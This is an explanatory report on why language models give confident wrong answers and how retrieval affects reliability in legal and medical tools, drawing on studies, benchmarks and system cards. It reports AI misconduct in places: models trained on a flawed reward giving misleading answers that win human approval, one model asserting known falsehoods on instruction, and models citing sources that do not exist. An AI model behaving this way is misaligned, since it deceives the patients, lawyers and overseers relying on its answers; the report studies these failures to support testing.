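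The team then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the passages, the training did not improve the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so the subjects often chose "unsure". This suggests that the misleading answers come mostly from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. The result also means that a hospital that chooses between models by asking which answers its staff like could reject the more accurate one.

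### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models with their post-trained versions. They asked each one 22,267 short factual questions from two public collections and took its most likely answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p_1, …, p_T, they defined confidence as

p̄ = exp((1/T) Σ_t ln p_t)

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 has a confidence of 0.96. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

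| Model | Confident errors, before | After | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35. Part of that increase arose because the models became more confident overall, and 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct answers also passed the threshold. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, adjust for this. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers in which it had 95% confidence. All five models met that standard before post-training, and none did afterwards.

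Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were real, including the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. In one of the collections, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Many less commonly prescribed drugs and minor court rulings are probably about that obscure.

Most of these confident errors persisted when the researchers asked each question ten more times at a temperature of 0.7 (68.4% for Mistral and 72.3% for Qwen3 8B). At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, so the higher setting is better for testers who resample. Even then, only about one reply in eight or nine gave the correct answer.

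Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. That fall seems too large to be a general effect of post-training, because Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 on six models that were already post-trained chat or instruction versions. The 0.51 probably comes from confident answers alone, since a similar test restricted to those gave 0.52 to 0.54. Semantic entropy works poorly on such answers because it depends on variation, and they were chosen for having very little. It can still be useful for a post-trained model's less certain answers.

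The models still carried some signal of uncertainty. Among confident answers, the spread of probability over the next possible tokens separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen3 8B. A classifier that used Mistral's internal states after extended DPO reached about 0.8.

### How much the chat format contributes

Post-trained models normally receive each question in a chat format, with markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends. To test whether this format caused the overconfidence, the researchers also gave three of these models the questions without it.

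| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question | Share of the increase that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the training itself probably has an effect. But the paper attributes most of the increase to the training, which its own counts don't support. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral and most of it for the other two models. The prompts also weren't quite the same, because only the base models received an instruction and two worked examples.

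The exact sizes are also unreliable because the paper's results are inconsistent. Qwen3 8B's confident errors rose tenfold in this comparison but 35-fold in the main one. Post-training lowered every model's accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main comparison, but in a breakdown in the appendix accuracy rose, for example from 45% to 60% for Mistral on trivia. Confident errors increased in every version of the results, but it is unclear from the paper whether the models' answers became more or less accurate overall.

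### Which stage of training does it

Tülu 3, an open project based on Llama 3.1 8B, published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage confident errors arise.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

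Confident errors quadrupled when the model was trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Imitation rewards a model for putting all its probability on one wording, whether or not it knows the fact. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then added more errors than any other stage. Confident errors rose by another 37% in the final stage, even though software rather than human raters checked the answers to tasks such as mathematics problems.

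Human preferences are therefore only part of the explanation. The researchers' own DPO experiments mainly used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the answers, so the study is better evidence about post-training in general than about human raters.

A second series, based on Mistral, shows how much the measure depends on the form of the answer. The base model made 186 confident errors, the fine-tuned version 13 and the DPO version 655. The fine-tuned version's count was low because it had learned to reply in full sentences, where ordinary words such as "the" or "official" could easily have been different, which lowered the average probability, and not because it had become more cautious. When the threshold was lowered from 0.95 to 0.80, the fine-tuned version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

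### Putting a ceiling on the reward

The proposed remedy follows from the shape of the DPO loss. Because the push towards a wider gap never stops, Huang and colleagues argue, training goes on making the model surer of an answer even when it has no knowledge to support it. Their version stops the push at a ceiling M:

loss = −ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = 3.8 × exp(−H/ln |V|)

H is the entropy of the model's predictions before this training, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 if the model was certain at the start (H = 0) and 1.4 if it was as uncertain as possible, in which case training on that pair stops much sooner.

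The researchers applied both versions to the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After eight passes through the training data, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the version that has a ceiling. The 35.3% reduction in the paper's summary is relative to standard DPO. The version with a ceiling was also more accurate, at 47.6% compared with 43.8%.

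The reduction was only 2.4% after a single pass, and developers seldom make as many as eight passes. The ceiling mostly prevented new damage from prolonged training and removed few of the errors left by earlier post-training. Calibration still got worse over ten passes, though less than with standard DPO.

Fixes applied after training did little to reduce confident errors in these models. Telling the model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 5.6% of them, and the best of five methods removed 8.3%. GPT-5 improved greatly when warned about false details, which suggests that bigger models may respond better to such instructions.

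The study tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and their answers were short, usually a name. It measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its words, which users never see. A model can put a high probability on every word of "I'm not sure, but it may be 5 mg", and a reader would not call that a confident error even if the dose were wrong. The findings are good evidence that ordinary post-training can damage calibration, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current medical or legal tool is confidently wrong.

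### Rewarding accuracy and doubt

Post-training can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI post-trained both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, yet GPT-5-mini declined far more of the SimpleQA questions. The behavior a developer rewards seems to matter more than whether it post-trains the model.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO but ranked the answers by accuracy instead of human preference. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2's chat version, which had gone through RLHF. DPO increased confident errors in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking of the answers must account for much of the difference.

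*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways ordinary post-training encourages false claims. Example answers written by people often contain facts the model never learned, so imitating them trains it to make claims that go beyond what it has learned. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to longer, more detailed answers, which have more room for errors. For questions of fact, the researchers therefore trained the model on answers it produced itself and added preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy. The model's answers became more factual, and it followed instructions about as well as before.

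More recent work rewards the model for judging its own reliability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer along with a probability q that the answer was right. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would give the model no incentive to report uncertainty. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward improved it with no loss of accuracy.

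This method needs questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and trivia but scarce in the harder parts of law and medicine. The improvement extended to kinds of questions that the training had not covered, but a hospital would still have to check whether the model's "80% sure" answers about drug interactions are correct 80% of the time.

### What developers report about newer models

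Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. These results can show whether a new model makes fewer errors than earlier ones, but not whether human feedback is the reason, because the models also differ in data, size and other training.

Error rates have mostly fallen with newer models, but not steadily. GPT-5.2 Thinking made fewer errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking in OpenAI's tests, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 Thinking. According to AIgazine, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of its answers, and both rates rose with GPT-5.1.

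Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. But its card for Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is the fault that Huang and colleagues studied, now reported by a developer in a much more capable model, though the description doesn't give a rate.

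A model's net score can stay nearly the same even when it declines to answer less often. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In the same card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A vendor's instructions to a legal or medical tool could therefore affect the tool's honesty, which is another reason to test the finished product.

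An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far more cautious. On factual questions in several languages, it answered 12.1% wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. It got about 33% right, so 27% of the answers it did give were wrong. Its score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. On a separate test of questions with false premises, it scored 80.0%.

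GPT-5.4 had the opposite profile on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions across many subjects. AIgazine gives its accuracy as roughly 50% and its hallucination rate as close to 89%. The hallucination rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.4 was therefore right on about half of all the questions, wrong on about 45%, and declined only about 5%.

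The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. Because these are real failures, they are a useful test of whether a new model repeats old mistakes. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and they are most likely to miss plausible errors stated confidently.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise in which experts used it for biological research. The model tended to overestimate how new a small variation on existing work was. This finding concerns the model's judgement of ideas, so it does not show how often the model gets a dose or a citation wrong. It suggests that a model's confidence needs testing separately for each kind of judgement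 users will ask it to make.

### Comparing two versions of a model

A hospital or law firm usually can't compare a commercial model with its base version, but it can compare the version it uses now with the one the supplier wants it to adopt. Both versions should answer the same questions, with the same instructions and search settings. The tester then sorts every reply into one of four groups. These figures are invented.

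| Result on 1,000 questions | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 740 |
| Wrong, stated as fact | 90 | 150 |
| Wrong, but with a clear warning of doubt | 60 | 50 |
| Declined to answer | 150 | 60 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the new version is four percentage points more accurate. But it also gives two thirds more wrong answers without any warning, which matters most to a patient or a busy lawyer. If a wrong answer of either kind loses three points, the new version's score falls from 250 to 140.

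The graders should decide what counts as a clear warning before they see the replies. "I could not confirm this dose" counts, but "Doctors generally advise" does not. If the tool reports a probability, the tester can also compare it with the share of correct answers in each probability band, the method behind GPT-4's calibration figures.

Testing both versions on the same questions makes small changes easier to detect, because the tester can ignore the questions on which both did equally well. Suppose the new version gave confident wrong answers to 40 questions that the current version answered safely, and the reverse happened on 20. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur between 1% and 2% of the time. The tester should read the answers to all 60 questions, since a few new errors about doses could outweigh many corrected dates.

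Any threshold for sending answers to a person must also be reset for the new version. Suppose a clinic reviews every answer on which fewer than nine of ten repeated replies agree. If post-training has made the new model's errors more consistent, fewer of them will fall below that threshold. The clinic would review fewer answers and might take this as an improvement, even though it was missing more of the errors.

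Organisations that train a model further on their own staff's ratings run the same risk as the original developer. A doctor who gives an answer a thumbs-up without checking the dose is rating how convincing it was. It is safer to have someone verify the claims first, and to ask staff which answer they prefer only when both are correct.

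## Whether giving the model documents makes answers more reliable

Retrieval augmentation adds documents to the prompt when a question needs them. This gives a model information that post-training can't, such as a court ruling issued after training or the allergy in a particular patient's notes. It prevents many errors, but it isn't the cure for hallucination that legal publishers have advertised, because it also introduces new kinds of error. These need different remedies, since a better search engine won't help if the model misreads the documents it retrieves.

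### From a question to a cited answer

The developer first splits a collection of documents, such as court opinions or clinical guidelines, into passages. A separate model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the user's question. If q is the question's vector and d is a passage's, the software can rank the passages by

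similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software copies the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

A search can retrieve text that resembles a question but doesn't help answer it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool credited him with a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers suspect that the search retrieved this case because the plaintiff is named William Luther and the short court order uses the word "judge" nine times.

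### Finding the step that failed

The examples in this table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The right document is missing | The collection has no NHS guidance on warfarin | Look for the guidance in the collection directly |
| The search finds the wrong document | It returns a page on warfarin and diet | Supply the guidance by hand |
| The document is outdated | It returns an old edition | Supply the old and current editions together |
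| The model picks the wrong passage | The guidance is one of 16 passages, and the model uses another | Supply the guidance alone, then among irrelevant passages |
| The model misreads the passage | It drops "unless a doctor has agreed" | Supply only the relevant passage |
| The model answers from memory | It gives a paracetamol limit that it learned in training | Supply a copy with a different limit |

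Supplying the correct document by hand is the most useful of these tests because it separates errors in finding the document from errors in using it. Suppose a tool gets 60 questions wrong, and 35 of those answers become right once the tester adds the correct document. The search or the collection probably caused those 35 errors, and the tester can tell which by checking whether the collection contains each document. The model answered the other 25 questions wrong even with the correct document.

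The tester can then change one fact in the document, for example by lowering the paracetamol limit from four tablets to three. A model that still answers "four" is answering from its training. The change should be plausible, because a model should reject an absurd dose. As in the rewording tests, the tester should also repeat the 60 questions word for word as a control.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

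Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested the publishers' claims on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them, so they could not choose questions they had already seen the tools fail. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam practice material. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

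The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and valid sources supported its key points. They called it incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but had no sources. They called it hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim that the source did not support. A fourth person, given only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

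The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and Practical Law. Ask Practical Law AI is less reliable than Lexis+ AI, although both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. It gave far fewer complete answers, because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, and nearly half of those complete answers contained a hallucination.

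All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, neither was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Much of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of its answers would contain an error. Length may therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

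The tools did well on questions with false premises, where their accuracy was highest. The grading was more generous on those questions, though, because a refusal counted as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucinated answer. An answer could have more than one.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
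|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them. In one answer, it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. These explanations are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model. Supplying the passages by hand would have settled many of the doubtful cases.

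### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for researching cases and statutes, as reported in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). But the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access after the study came out, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

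Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. He suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues did choose hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But hallucinations were also common on their general research questions, so the unusual ones can't explain the whole difference. Dahn's reply omits the company's questions and grading rules, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

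Dahn (2024) later argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* for calling these failures errors and considering how much harm they do. This approach makes as much sense in law as in medicine.

Jeff Pfeifer, a senior product executive at LexisNexis, told Legal Dive that the company's data suggested a much lower rate. He added that a new version, released in late April 2024, addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI by 22 April and acknowledge that their results don't cover that version. Pfeifer also repeated the claim that the tool's linked citations are "hallucination-free", explaining that a link lets the user open the source. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard even if it linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

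Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, admires the study but considers it out of date. He argues in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) that legal tools have improved so much that critics should stop citing the study's rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites them, stating in the present tense that such tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

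Charlotin is probably right about the rates, since the study tested products from early 2024, but he gives no newer error rate for the same products, so the size of the improvement is unknown. He also rejects the claim that retrieval or any other technique has eliminated hallucination, and he found that most vendors have stopped making it. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to one that describes the citations as "trustworthy". By then, one litigant had quoted the original post to a court to explain relying on the tool. The court imposed a $3,500 fine.

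### Legal databases and the open web

In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search on about 200 questions from US law firms. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the legal tools scored 78% to 81%. The legal tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only where a question needed the latest information, probably because the legal tools often search only their own databases. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%, partly because the lawyers'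 shorter answers left out points that the law firms expected.

The report compares two kinds of retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval itself helps. The 80% also can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65%, because the questions differed and Vals AI gave partial credit. On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it could not find the right documents, but it sometimes answered from memory anyway and earned points. A tester who wants a tool to rely on its documents should score such answers separately.

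Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the report. Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, and at least one of them was a Vals AI customer. The report therefore can't show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved since the Stanford study.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial, compared the work law students produced with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, and with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school magazine, each of 127 students did six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers randomized which assignments each student did under which condition.

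LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Each tool was used for about 254 assignments, so the rates are roughly one hallucination per 85 assignments and one per 23. If the tools were equally prone to hallucination, 14 errors would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The result favours Vincent AI but doesn't prove that its retrieval of documents made the difference, because the products also used different models and prompts.

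The quality of students' work improved more with o1-preview, even though the other tool produced fewer hallucinations. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except on an assignment about a single complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), where o1-preview did improve accuracy. Students received the complaint with their instructions, so the task resembles the test of supplying the correct document by hand. The result suggests that a model without a legal database can still do well when someone else has found the source.

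### Where retrieval helps and hurts in medicine

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined each step from retrieval to the final answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers, working from a list of 1,924 facts that good answers would need to contain.

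The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained a required fact, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

The models then chose poorly among the passages. About 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43% of those Llama cited. This is better than choosing at random, but GPT-4o left about half of the relevant passages uncited and Llama left nearly three quarters. Even with real documents available, the models also cited sources that the search had not supplied, which made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these sources and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

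With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Those are net losses of 12 and 2 answers out of 200, so they are weak evidence on their own. The effect on missing information is easier to trace. This table gives the share of required facts that appeared in the answers.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without retrieval | GPT-4o, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
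|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, the models were less likely to mention that fact than when they received no documents. For example, a model that would otherwise warn that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin might leave this out because none of the passages mentions it. The first two rows are harder to interpret because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the evidence for it.

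The researchers then made two changes. They had the model reason about the question first, and the software used that reasoning to search. They also added a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, that removed passages that seemed irrelevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions came from five public collections, and the case reports came from the medical journal *JAMA*.

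| Model | Exams, ordinary retrieval | Exams, improved retrieval | Cases, ordinary retrieval | Cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval made GPT-5.4 less accurate on both sets. On the 2,374 exam questions, the 95% confidence interval for the loss was 1.3 to 3.9 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The improved version recovered most of the loss but gave no gain. A strong model probably already knows most of what is in standard medical texts, so the passages add little, and irrelevant ones can mislead it.

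Despite these results, hospitals still need retrieval for their own protocols, new guidelines and patients' records, which no model could have learned in training. Exams and published cases mostly test established knowledge instead. Retrieval also improves citations more than accuracy. Web search greatly reduced the medical failure rates in HalluHard, which counts a claim as failed if its source does not support it.

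Even when accuracy improved, the cited evidence was still unreliable. In the case reports the experts reviewed, 36% of the passages Llama 3.1 8B cited with improved retrieval were irrelevant. In a separate review of records from 40 skin patients, the answers missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, whether the model had ordinary retrieval, improved retrieval or none.

### Why a real source can hide a false claim

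A misreported case is harder for a lawyer to notice than an invented one, because the link opens a real opinion on the right subject, while a search for an invented case finds nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' summary of the legal study, warns that citations to misreported cases may be "even more pernicious" than invented cases, because users may trust the answer too much.

A lawyer could have missed one of the Lexis+ AI errors even after checking the cited case in a citator. The researchers asked which standard courts use to review abortion restrictions, and the tool gave the one from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and the tool displayed a positive citator symbol beside it. To catch the error,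 the lawyer had to notice that the standard came from *Casey* and check that case too.

Westlaw's tool sometimes made the opposite mistake, relying on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues think the software may add citations after the model has written the answer and leave out cases that the citator flags. If so, the reader sees the false statement without the warning that would have exposed it. This is another reason to check uncited statements as well as cited ones.

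Kim and colleagues give a similar medical example. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study. The study used a 400 mg dose to measure how the body processes the drug, and did not address which dose was safe. A doctor who skimmed the study for the number would find it and might take that as confirmation.

Retrieval can increase the number of errors that pass a quick check. Suppose a model without retrieval makes 1,000 cited claims, of which 100 cite invented sources and 50 misreport real ones. With retrieval, no claims cite invented sources, but 70 misreport real ones. The total falls from 150 errors to 70, but a user who checks only that each source exists would miss 70 errors instead of 50.

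Neither group of researchers measured how often readers miss such errors. A law firm could measure this by planting invented cases and misreported real ones, then comparing how many of each its lawyers catch. A hospital can run a similar test by planting mistakes in practice notes.

### Tools that search again and check themselves

Some tools search several times or check their citations before showing an answer. A second search can correct the first, but it can also be based on the same wrong idea. In one child's case, the initial hypothesis from the model in Kim and colleagues' improved system was parvovirus B19. The software searched for evidence about that virus and never found the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. A hospital can test for this problem by running the tool on cases in which the obvious diagnosis is wrong and reading its search log. The log should show searches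 for evidence against the initial hypothesis as well as for it.

Automatic checks don't guarantee sound citations. LexisNexis advertised that every prompt to Lexis+ AI went through at least "five crucial checkpoints", yet the tool hallucinated on 17% of the Stanford questions. Even GPT-5 raised more false alarms than correct alarms when it checked legal citations. A model that checks its own answer may also misread the source the same way twice.

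The tester should save the answers from before and after the check and have an expert grade both. If the check removes 30 of 40 unsupported claims but also deletes 12 correct warnings about drug interactions, the final answers may be more dangerous even though they contain fewer false claims.

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing any retrieval tool with the same model without retrieval, on questions like those its users will ask. They also advise repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search system, the document collection or the intended use changes. For instance, a hospital that switches from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 could find that retrieval used to improve accuracy but now lowers it.
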